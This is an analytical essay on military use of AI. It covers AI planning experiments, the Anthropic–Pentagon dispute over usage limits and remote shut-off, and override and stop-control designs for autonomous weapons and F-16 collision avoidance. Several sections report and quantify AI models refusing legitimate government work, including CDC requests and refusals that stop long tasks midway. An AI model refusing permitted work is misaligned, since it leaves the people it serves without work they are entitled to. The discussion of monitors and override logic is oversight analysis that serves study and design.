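Supporters argue that AI planning tools give commanders more options, and the Air Force's experiments provide some evidence for this. In one experiment, DASH 2, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as the human teams. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

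The next experiment, DASH 3, took place that autumn with American, British and Canadian personnel. People took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable. At these rates, if a staff drew up three plans and the best tool ten, as in DASH 2, the commander would have on average 1.4 usable plans from the staff and 9.7 from the tool. Col. John Ohlund, who led the work, told Henley that exploring many plans and executing only some keeps options open as the situation develops. On the measure of flexibility used here, the commander would have more options and could switch between them faster.

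Ohlund also gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers put participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. The company behind the best tool had reworked all the briefing data so that its software could read it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Staff working on familiar problems would probably do better than 48%, but war also produces unfamiliar problems under stress, so the comparison is at least partly fair.

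A bigger difficulty is that somebody has to check the plans. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and an officer who spent one minute on each plan would need five hours to check all 300. Henley mentions one algorithm whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time before a possible adjustment. At that rate, 90 of the 300 would be faulty. In practice the software will rank the plans and the officer will look at the top few, so the commander will again have a short list, and what is on it will depend on the scoring rule. Many of the 300 may also be small variations on one idea, and if they all draw on a maintenance list that wrongly omits three aircraft, none of them will use those aircraft.

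Commanders could change the ranking themselves. In 2019, Air Force general David Kumashiro suggested that commanders might adjust the parameters of their subordinates' AI advisers, according to Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI*. This would let a commander correct a bad goal across a whole force at once, but a mistaken adjustment would spread just as quickly.

### Evidence that would decide the question

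The published DASH results cover how fast the tools worked, how many plans they produced and how many were valid, but not whether officers considered a wider range of ideas or made better choices. Critics have even less data. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) states that early military systems have already narrowed the options people perceive before review begins, but gives no figures. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* and Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* make similar arguments, also without measurements.

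A better test would randomly assign staff teams to plan without AI, plan with an AI tool from the start, or plan without it for the first twenty minutes. In half of the problems, the best plan should depend on a fact missing from the software's data, such as that a ford marked impassable on the map can be crossed. Partway through, the organisers would take away a unit or change the rules of engagement. Judges who did not know which teams had used AI would count the clearly different, useful plans each team considered. They would also record whether the team found the best plan and how long it took to switch plans.

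Software narrows the options only if teams consider fewer useful ones with it than without it. Staff officers already have habits and favourite plans. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), a study of AI agents that make choices for people, found that both humans' and AI's choices were less varied than a random draw from everything available.

If the teams with AI did at least as well on every kind of problem and switched faster, that would be strong evidence that the tools widen the options. If they did better only when the software had all the relevant facts, and worse when it lacked one, the tools would be narrowing the options in the cases where an override matters most. This mixed result seems more likely given the sepsis study, in which clinicians followed poor lists as well as good ones. Results from the teams that started alone would show whether twenty minutes of unaided thinking is enough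 to prevent this narrowing.

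## Limits set by the company that supplies the AI

A general-purpose AI model such as Claude may summarise intelligence for one military office and write code for another. The company that built it is outside the chain of command but decides much of what the model will and won't do. Contract terms, trained refusals, technical controls and new versions of the model can all change what a force is able to do with it.

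### Who can lift each kind of limit

Contract terms limit what a customer may use the model for, and sometimes the contract is the only means of enforcing them. Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for national security agencies, came with terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. An officer who ignored the terms would have put the Pentagon in breach of contract, but the terms could not have stopped the software from working.

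Refusals learned in training are part of the model, so there is no separate setting to turn off. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes two kinds in Claude: Anthropic has blocked Claude from certain tasks, such as making chemical or nuclear weapons, and also trains it on a "constitution", a set of principles that include weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy. Testers can check a list of forbidden tasks fairly easily, but principles are harder to check because the model applies them to each new request, and nobody can list in advance every case in which it will decline.

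Technical controls are separate programs that screen what goes into a model or comes out of it. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each request. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Claude models do not change once a customer has installed them, so Anthropic has to train a new version to add or remove refusals. The Pentagon then decides whether to install it.

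The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Kind of limit | Who can lift it | How fast | Can a commander in the field lift it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The company and the Pentagon's contracting officials, by agreement | Days to months | No, though the software may not prevent a breach |
| Refusal learned in training | The company, by training another version | Weeks or months, including tests | No |
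| Technical control | Whoever runs it: the company, a cloud provider or the force | Possibly minutes | Only if the force runs it and has given the commander that power |
| Change in a new version | Officials who choose which version to run, by keeping the old one | Quickly, if the old one is still available | Usually not |

### From negotiation to blacklisting

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the two prohibitions were in force from the start. The government nevertheless gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage terms were looser than those for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

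The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy followed on 9 January 2026. By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

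Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

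The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 3 March he made the designation formal under two laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, although his memo of 2 March had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

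The two sides had disagreed about two uses, but the removal order covered every use. An analyst who used Claude to translate intercepted messages would have to find another tool, even though nobody had objected to that work.

### Whether a supplier may hold a veto

The Pentagon's main argument was that a supplier should have no say over lawful operations. In his memo, Michael wrote that terms stricter than the law gave Anthropic an "operational veto". He later said that at a meeting on 4 December, the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition. That would be a permitting override with a company executive as the approver. If a target is in view for ten minutes and the call takes fifteen, the exception would come too late. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions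 about the conduct of war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive.

Michael also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael said the question raised concern that the company might disable its software. But he identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to it.

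Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that Claude is not reliable enough. Amodei told Michael that the model could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the proposed limits came from knowledge of how these models fail, and he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected to mass surveillance for different reasons, arguing that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

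The reliability argument is a good reason for a limit today, because a model's maker has probably seen more of its failures than anyone else. Tests can settle whether a model is reliable enough, and the Pentagon's own directive requires realistic testing before an autonomous weapon enters service. If a later model passed, the argument would no longer apply, but the contract would still leave the decision to Anthropic. The surveillance objection would remain, since a better model could be used to watch more people. That objection is largely about what the law should allow, and the Pentagon can fairly answer that Congress should decide this.

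Anthropic's best reply is that it was declining to sell a product for two purposes, and that it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth himself said there were many other suppliers. Calling this a veto seems wrong as long as the Pentagon can switch. The word becomes more accurate once a force has built an operation around one model and cannot replace that model in time.

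### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

At first the Pentagon's case depended heavily on the idea that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. Michael warned in his memo that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during combat, and in a declaration of 17 March he called this reasonably likely. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of Claude.

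Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. They stated that after handing over the model, the company cannot access it, change it, shut it down or read the Pentagon's requests. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The California court found that the Pentagon had produced no evidence against any of this. The Pentagon told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern", and did not claim that its own audit had found tampering.

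Both witnesses work for Anthropic, but the Pentagon was running the model on its own systems and had strong reason to contradict them. Claude Gov therefore probably had no remote shut-off. This conclusion does not apply to a model that runs on its supplier's servers, because the supplier could stop answering requests.

A supplier could more plausibly change what a force can do by releasing new versions of its model. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A force can turn down an upgrade, but its old model will soon be well behind its enemies' models.

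Tests before installation reduce this risk but don't remove it. Suppose a new version mishandles one in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind. A test with 500 such requests has only a 39% chance of exposing the fault, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000. Tests also cannot expose a fault that appears only in situations the testers never tried. Testing has these limits for every company's models, however, and the Pentagon conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

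### Opposite rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. The California court suspended the government's actions on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

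On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The law in that case, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed that he had considered any. The Pentagon conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

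On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. The majority held that the law requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority relied on the refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users.

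Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had worried at the hearing in May that the model might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the opinion, he gave weight to the "deeply sobering prospect" of models that shut down unexpectedly and make operations fail, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break without examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

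Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only acts meant to subvert and deceive, because it appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that the company that replaces Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The trade association CCIA made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

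Henderson's reading fits the wording of the statute better, because the majority's sense of "manipulates" would cover almost any supplier that restricts its product, such as a phone maker that blocks unapproved apps. But the majority was right that the company's good intentions don't help a commander whose model refuses a task.

The two rulings differ more on the facts than on the law. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. But Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the government acted because the company had refused a contract term.

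The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

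### What the government now asks of suppliers

NSPM-11, the White House's June memorandum, requires that no supplier be able to disable the military's AI systems, and calls for those systems to be steerable. Evidence in the California case indicates that Claude Gov already met the first requirement, since Anthropic could not reach an installed model. It is less clear how the memorandum applies to refusals learned in training. The supplier doesn't disable anything when a model declines a request, but an officer who cannot get an answer would probably not consider the model steerable.

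An "any lawful use" term has a similar gap, because it changes the contract but not the model. The Pentagon made the same point in California, arguing that, regardless of contractual rights, Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance to reflect the company's own moral judgments. Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing.

Other laboratories have been more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth told Amodei in February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which reportedly included a "safety layer". In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater", but his opinion is weak evidence of how well the layer works because OpenAI was a rival that had just taken the business.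 The arrangement suggests that a company can accept broad terms and still keep technical controls. A commander who uses such a model needs to know whether the controls can block a request that the contract allows, and who can turn them off, including at night.

### How often a model refuses legitimate work

The best-documented refusals come from a civilian agency. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main U.S. public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, probably because fighting an epidemic involves some of the same questions as starting one. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. A military unit that has to clean up after a nerve gas attack would face the same kind of refusals.

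Anthropic says that, apart from the dispute over terms, its government customers gave only positive feedback on Claude's performance. This is the company's own account, and Claude may still refuse some requests from satisfied customers. But the feedback suggests that a version made for government causes fewer problems than the commercial one.

A commander needs a refusal rate measured on the unit's own work. Staff can collect real requests from past operations and exercises, run them through the exact version of the model they will use, and count the refusals. Small tests can mislead, because even if a model answers all of 200 requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence).

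Even a low refusal rate matters when the model works through a long task by itself. If it has a 1% chance of refusing at each step, and the steps are independent, a 40-step task has a 33% chance of stopping before it is finished. An officer who comes back an hour later may find the work incomplete.

An officer who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. A vague or incomplete answer on a sensitive subject is worse, because the staff may take it for the best one available. A test should therefore count the refusals and also have experts grade the answers.

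### Before relying on a supplier's model

A commander should first find out which version of the model the unit will use and where it runs. If the supplier objects to the mission or the network fails, a model on the company's servers could stop working, while one on the force's own computers keeps working.

Before the operation, the commander's lawyers should check the contract against the planned mission. They need to settle doubtful cases with the contracting office, because the military and the company may interpret "mass surveillance" or "lethal autonomous warfare" differently. For example, a drone unit that uses a model to sort video and suggest targets, with a person approving each attack, might think the ban on lethal autonomous warfare clearly doesn't apply to it, but it should get written confirmation. If an exception requires a phone call, the staff should have the number and should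 have timed the call in an exercise.

As a fixed rule, the unit should not update the AI during an operation unless the update fixes something urgent, and it should repeat its tests after every update. It should also keep the old version installed for as long as the contract allows.

Finally, the staff need another way to do the work when the model refuses. Suppose they have 30 minutes to produce a report that takes 5 minutes with the model and two hours by hand. If the model refuses 2% of such requests, the average time is 7.4 minutes, but one report in fifty will be more than an hour and a half late. A second model from another company could produce the refused report in another 5 minutes. If it also refused 2% of requests, independently of the first, both would refuse only one report in 2,500. Their refusals probably will not be independent, because companies train their models to avoid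 many of the same subjects. The staff should therefore test the second model on the requests that the first one refused.

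## Who may override, and how the control should work

Staff can try another AI model if one refuses a request, but when a weapon won't fire, or is about to fire at the wrong target, somebody needs a control that changes what it does and the authority to use it. The fullest published design for such a control comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that he proposed the work to the U.S. Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. The work produced a prototype that ran in simulation. Arkin said that the Defense Department gives researchers little or no feedback, and he did not know whether it would ever use the design.

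### How Arkin's governor decides

Arkin's "ethical governor" is software that sits between a robot's decision-making and its weapons, and checks each attack against explicit rules, called constraints, before the robot can carry it out. Forbidding constraints, which come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, rule out certain attacks, such as one that would damage a hospital. Obligating constraints, which come from the rules of engagement for that mission, require certain attacks, such as one on any enemy convoy.

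The governor checks the forbidding constraints first. If the attack would violate any of them, the robot may not fire. If it violates none, the robot still may not fire unless an obligating constraint applies. If the attack passes both checks, the governor searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm to civilians, and it blocks the attack if even that harm is too great for the importance of the target. The outcome is a single variable, permission-to-fire, which is either true or false.

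One simulation re-enacted a 2006 event in which American forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulated drone identified the fighters and was obligated to attack them, but the governor refused permission because they were in a cemetery, which counted as cultural property. In another simulation, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor permitted the attack after finding a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, although it might kill the people in the taxi.

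Before a mission, a companion program called the responsibility advisor requires the operator to accept each obligation separately, review any prohibitions that have changed since their training, and type their name to take responsibility. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe a small trial in which an experimenter played an inexperienced user. The program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions in two scenarios. The trial showed that the software worked as intended, but not whether soldiers make better decisions with it, which the team planned to test later.

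### One person to stop, two to permit

The advisor also handles overrides. An override reverses whatever the governor has decided, through a logical operation called exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true:

final permission = governor's setting XOR override

| Governor's setting | Override | Final permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False (do not fire) | False | False | The robot does not fire |
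| False (do not fire) | True | True | Permitting override: the robot can fire despite the governor |
| True (may fire) | False | True | The robot fires |
| True (may fire) | True | False | Stopping override: the robot cannot fire |

In the convoy example, an operator who wanted to wait until the taxi had gone would use a stopping override. Bombing the cemetery would require a permitting override.

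The table treats the two alike, but their procedures are very different. A single operator can stop the robot immediately from the console. The screen shows which obligations the operator is setting aside, but they don't have to go through an explanation first. Arkin compared this control to a big red button.

To permit an attack, the operator has to review every forbidding constraint the attack would violate, along with an explanation and any expert opinion on similar cases, and tick the constraints off one by one. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, then have to send separate coded messages in the right order. After the override, the system automatically notifies higher authorities and sends a record to military lawyers. Arkin hoped this would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks.

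How much the second person helps depends on their judgment. Take the earlier example of a hundred blocked strikes, ninety of them sound and ten mistaken, and suppose that operators ask to override the limit every time. Each reviewer approves 90% of the sound strikes and 20% of the mistaken ones. With one reviewer, 81 sound strikes and 2 mistaken ones go ahead. With two who judge independently, about 73 sound strikes and 0.4 mistaken ones do. The second reviewer prevents 1.6 mistaken strikes but blocks about 8 sound ones, so requiring a second reviewer is worthwhile if a mistaken strike is at least five times as bad as blocking a sound one. That is a reasonable assumption in a town, but less so when the target is a missile launcher about to fire.

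A rule requiring a superior's approval prevents nothing if the superior approves whatever the operator sends, and it still takes time, during which a fleeting target may escape. A superior who watches the same video as the operator also tends to make the same mistakes. The superior should therefore have another source of information, such as a current list of protected sites or a line to troops near the target.

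Several people can each hold a stop control, since any one of them can stop an attack alone. If five people watch an attack and each independently has a 50% chance of stopping it if it is wrongful, together they miss about 3% of wrongful attacks. But if each also wrongly stops 1% of sound attacks, the force loses about 5% of those. A force can accept this loss for strikes that it can repeat an hour later. On a ship under missile attack, the captain would probably want only one or two people to have the control.

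### Whether to allow a permitting override at all

Arkin and his co-authors were unsure whether to include the permitting override. They wrote that "it may be wise to omit it entirely from the design", so that operators could not use it to break the laws of war, and the robot could then err only by not firing.

Yet the same paper gives a reason to include it. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a leader facing an imminent catastrophe may override the laws of war, and must then bear the guilt. Arkin and colleagues took this as possible grounds for an override that only humans could use and that would be hard to invoke.

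Such catastrophes are rare, and there are more ordinary reasons to overrule a governor. Its data may be wrong. For example, its map may show a cemetery that has since become a quarry. Its rule may also be cruder than the law. A simple rule against hitting hospitals omits the fact that a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy fires from it and ignores a warning. In either case, the attack the commander requests might be lawful.

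A force would do better to handle these cases separately. If the map is wrong, two people could correct it, and the governor would then produce a different result without anyone lifting a rule. If a rule of engagement is too strict for the situation, someone with the authority to change the rule should approve the override. Arkin suggests the operator's immediate superior, who may lack that authority because the rule may come from a headquarters several levels higher. With both options available, a force could leave out any override of the laws of war themselves and lose little.

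Close defence is again the exception, because there may be no time to find a second person. For weapons that shoot only at incoming missiles and aircraft, a permitting override by one trained operator may be better, provided no airliners are nearby.

### Why stopping and permitting need separate controls

The XOR rule is dangerous if engineers build it literally, with one control that reverses the governor's decision. Suppose the governor has permitted a drone to attack a truck, and an ambulance pulls up beside it. The operator presses the control to stop the attack, but a fraction of a second earlier the governor also detected the ambulance and withdrew permission. The press now reverses a refusal, so the drone can fire.

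The ambulance's arrival prompts both changes, so this is less of a coincidence than it may seem. Suppose the operator's press comes one second after the ambulance appears, and the software takes between zero and two seconds to recognise the ambulance, with every delay equally likely. Half the time, the governor withdraws permission before the press, and the press restores it.

If the override stays on after the press, the order no longer matters. The press stops the attack at first, but when the governor withdraws permission a moment later, the two changes cancel out:

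| Moment | Governor's setting | Stop pressed | Single XOR control | Separate stop control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ambulance arrives | May fire | No | Can fire | Can fire |
| The operator presses stop | May fire | Yes | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |
| The governor recognises the ambulance | Do not fire | Yes | Can fire | Cannot fire |

Arkin's safeguards would catch the case where the governor changes first, as long as the system checks the governor's setting when the operator presses the control and then requires a second person. They might miss the case in the table, where the operator made a valid stop and nobody has asked for a permitting override since, so nothing triggers the review.

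Two separate controls remove the hazard. One only stops and the other only permits:

final permission = (governor's setting OR permit) AND NOT stop

Once somebody has pressed stop, the control does not permit fire, whatever the governor does. If nobody has authorised a permit, a governor that withdraws permission can only prevent fire.

The permit control needs its own limits. If two people authorise an attack on a truck in the cemetery and the permit then stays on, the drone could also fire after a school bus arrives. Arkin's constraint-by-constraint review suggests having the two people lift only the rule about cemeteries, for that truck and for a few minutes, while the governor goes on applying every other rule. Releasing the stop control should not restart an attack. Resetting an emergency stop on a factory machine does not by itself restart the machine, and a weapon should likewise need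 a new decision to fire.

### A weapon that refuses only protected targets

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose something much simpler than Arkin's governor. People choose the target in the usual way, and the weapon's software checks for a short list of things it must not hit, such as a Red Cross symbol, a protected site or a signal of surrender. If one turns up unexpectedly in the target area, the weapon abandons the attack. It does not weigh civilian harm against military value, and it never starts an attack that a person did not order. Galliott and Scholz suggest that such software might have stopped a missile that hit a Red Cross facility, or a guided bomb that struck a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing.

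Because the weapon stops only for symbols it detects unexpectedly, planners can do much of what a permitting override would do before launch. If they already know about a red cross on a roof and have concluded that it is fake, they can program the weapon not to stop for it. People therefore overrule the software during planning, when they have more time and can ask a lawyer.

One objection is that enemies will paint red crosses on their ammunition stores. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is a war crime, that a force can check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that the conspicuous symbol makes a site easier to find. These replies are good for a warehouse, which will still be there after the check, but weaker for a truck, which could use a painted cross to escape one attack and be gone before the next.

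Enemies might also disguise a real symbol so that software misses it. In one experiment, researchers altered stop signs with markings that looked like ordinary wear, and image-recognition software read every one as a 45-mph speed-limit sign. When another team showed the same signs to software that first locates a sign in the whole scene, the software identified all of them correctly. Galliott and Scholz conclude that a trick that works at every distance, angle and light level is hard to imagine, though they want more research.

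Even if their optimism is misplaced, the proposal still looks sound, because a weapon that fails to recognise a real red cross does what an ordinary guided missile would have done. The main danger is that planners come to rely on the software and check targets less carefully, which could leave civilians worse off.

### The F-16 that takes control from its pilot

Armed forces already use one system that overrides a person. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, flies an F-16 away from the ground if the pilot is about to crash. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. As the danger grows, two arrowheads move towards each other on the pilot's display. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and hands back control.

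Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to under 4,400 feet while the instructor repeatedly radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground.

The designers gave the system three priorities, in this order: do no harm to the aircraft or pilot, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. Putting the system's purpose last makes sense because pilots can switch it off. If one version could prevent 98% of crashes but pulled up needlessly so often that half the pilots disabled it, it would prevent only 49%. A version that could prevent just 80% but that everyone left on would save far more people.

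To avoid false activations, the developers had test pilots fly at terrain and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit. This gave what Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call the nuisance budget, the interval in which the system has to act. It starts when pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance and ends at the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

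The test results were good. During a 1998 demonstration, an F-16 flew through desert hills about 200 feet above the ground, at more than 500 knots, without a false activation. A later programme made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. These were test flights, so they do not show how often false activations occur in ordinary squadrons. Edwards Air Force Base reported that the Air Force kept making changes after 2010 to reduce false activations.

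The pilot's override was harder to design. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account of the 1998 tests, reports that the team at first let pilots override the system at any time by moving the stick. A wrong movement lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet, enough to take it below its safe minimum height. So the team locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery. Pilots could still pull up harder, and they could cancel the manoeuvre by pressing a switch on the control stick or pushing with 19 pounds of force.

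The same approach would suit weapons. An operator should be able to cancel an automatic action completely with one deliberate movement, but a slight or accidental input should not partly change it. If an operator's nudge shifts a missile's aim without cancelling the attack, the missile may hit something that neither the operator nor the software selected.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both counts are undated, and the total may have risen. The Air Force was still upgrading the F-16 version in spring 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). The Navy is about to install the system on two of its jets, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install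 Auto GCAS* reports.

Pilots may also take more risks with Auto GCAS. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who expects the system to step in may fly more aggressively, and could use the arrowheads to judge how low to go. Likewise, an operator with a governor might approve a doubtful attack because they expect the software to block it if anything is wrong.

This record is strong evidence that software can usefully overrule a person who has seconds to act and may be unconscious. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because terrain does not move or disguise itself and a needless climb usually does little harm. Software that blocks an attack near a hospital does a similar job to Auto GCAS, since it prevents one well-defined kind of harm, but deciding to attack is a much harder task for software.

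### Objections to the governor

In *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, Fleischman argues that an ethical governor is impossible to build. To reproduce moral reasoning in full, software would need a complete description of the relevant rules and facts, and combat changes too fast for anyone to provide one. Fleischman concludes that computer scientists should condemn the project.

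Arkin argues that the governor only has to do better than human soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he points out that a robot does not have to protect itself by shooting first and does not seek revenge. He cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about 10% reported mistreating non-combatants and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents.

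The survey shows that soldiers could behave better, but not that a robot would do so. Arkin himself lists telling combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems remaining". The governor depends on this distinction, because if the recognition software confidently labels a farmer as a fighter, all the later checks start from that mistake. Fleischman's objection is therefore strong against a robot that decides for itself whom to attack. It is much weaker against a weapon like Galliott and Scholz's, which does not need a complete account of the battlefield to avoid a building marked with a red cross.

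Another objection is that the research makes killer robots look respectable. Fleischman (2015), in *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*, calls the governor an "ethical smoke-screen" for weapons that nobody should develop. Arkin thinks armies will use autonomous robots whatever researchers do, so somebody should work on ways to restrain them. Events have partly supported both views. Autonomous weapons have spread, as Arkin expected, but there is little sign that armies have adopted his governor, and people can easily cite a safeguard that exists only in papers without ever using it.

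*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) objects to autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. One reason to agree is that the law permits many attacks that a decent soldier would decline. In the convoy simulation, the governor found no violation and was obliged to attack, although the people in the taxi might die. A human might have waited two minutes for the taxi to leave. The stopping override allows a person to show that kind of mercy, but only if they are watching and have time to press the button.

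The review before a permitting override relies on a readable list of violated rules. Arkin kept the governor's rules explicit so that people could inspect them, but much current AI learns its behaviour from data, and if a learned model blocks an attack, there may be no list to show the operator. A force could still use a learned model to recognise objects and apply a small set of written rules to its output. The operator would then at least see which rule blocked the attack and how the model had classified the object.

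### What governments have promised

Governments have said much more about switching systems off than about making them exceed their limits. The main international text is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023. It calls for safeguards against failures, including the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, for example by disengaging or deactivating the system. The declaration is not legally binding. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

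The Pentagon made a similar commitment in its 2020 AI principles and repeated it in its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions.

None of these promises sets a time within which a stop must take effect or specifies who must be able to order it. "Unintended behaviour" clearly covers a malfunction, but it may not cover a weapon that follows its orders after the situation has changed, such as one that attacks a barracks where families have just taken shelter. An operator cannot deactivate a weapon that is out of contact, so a force could then meet the commitment only through time limits or checks built into the weapon.

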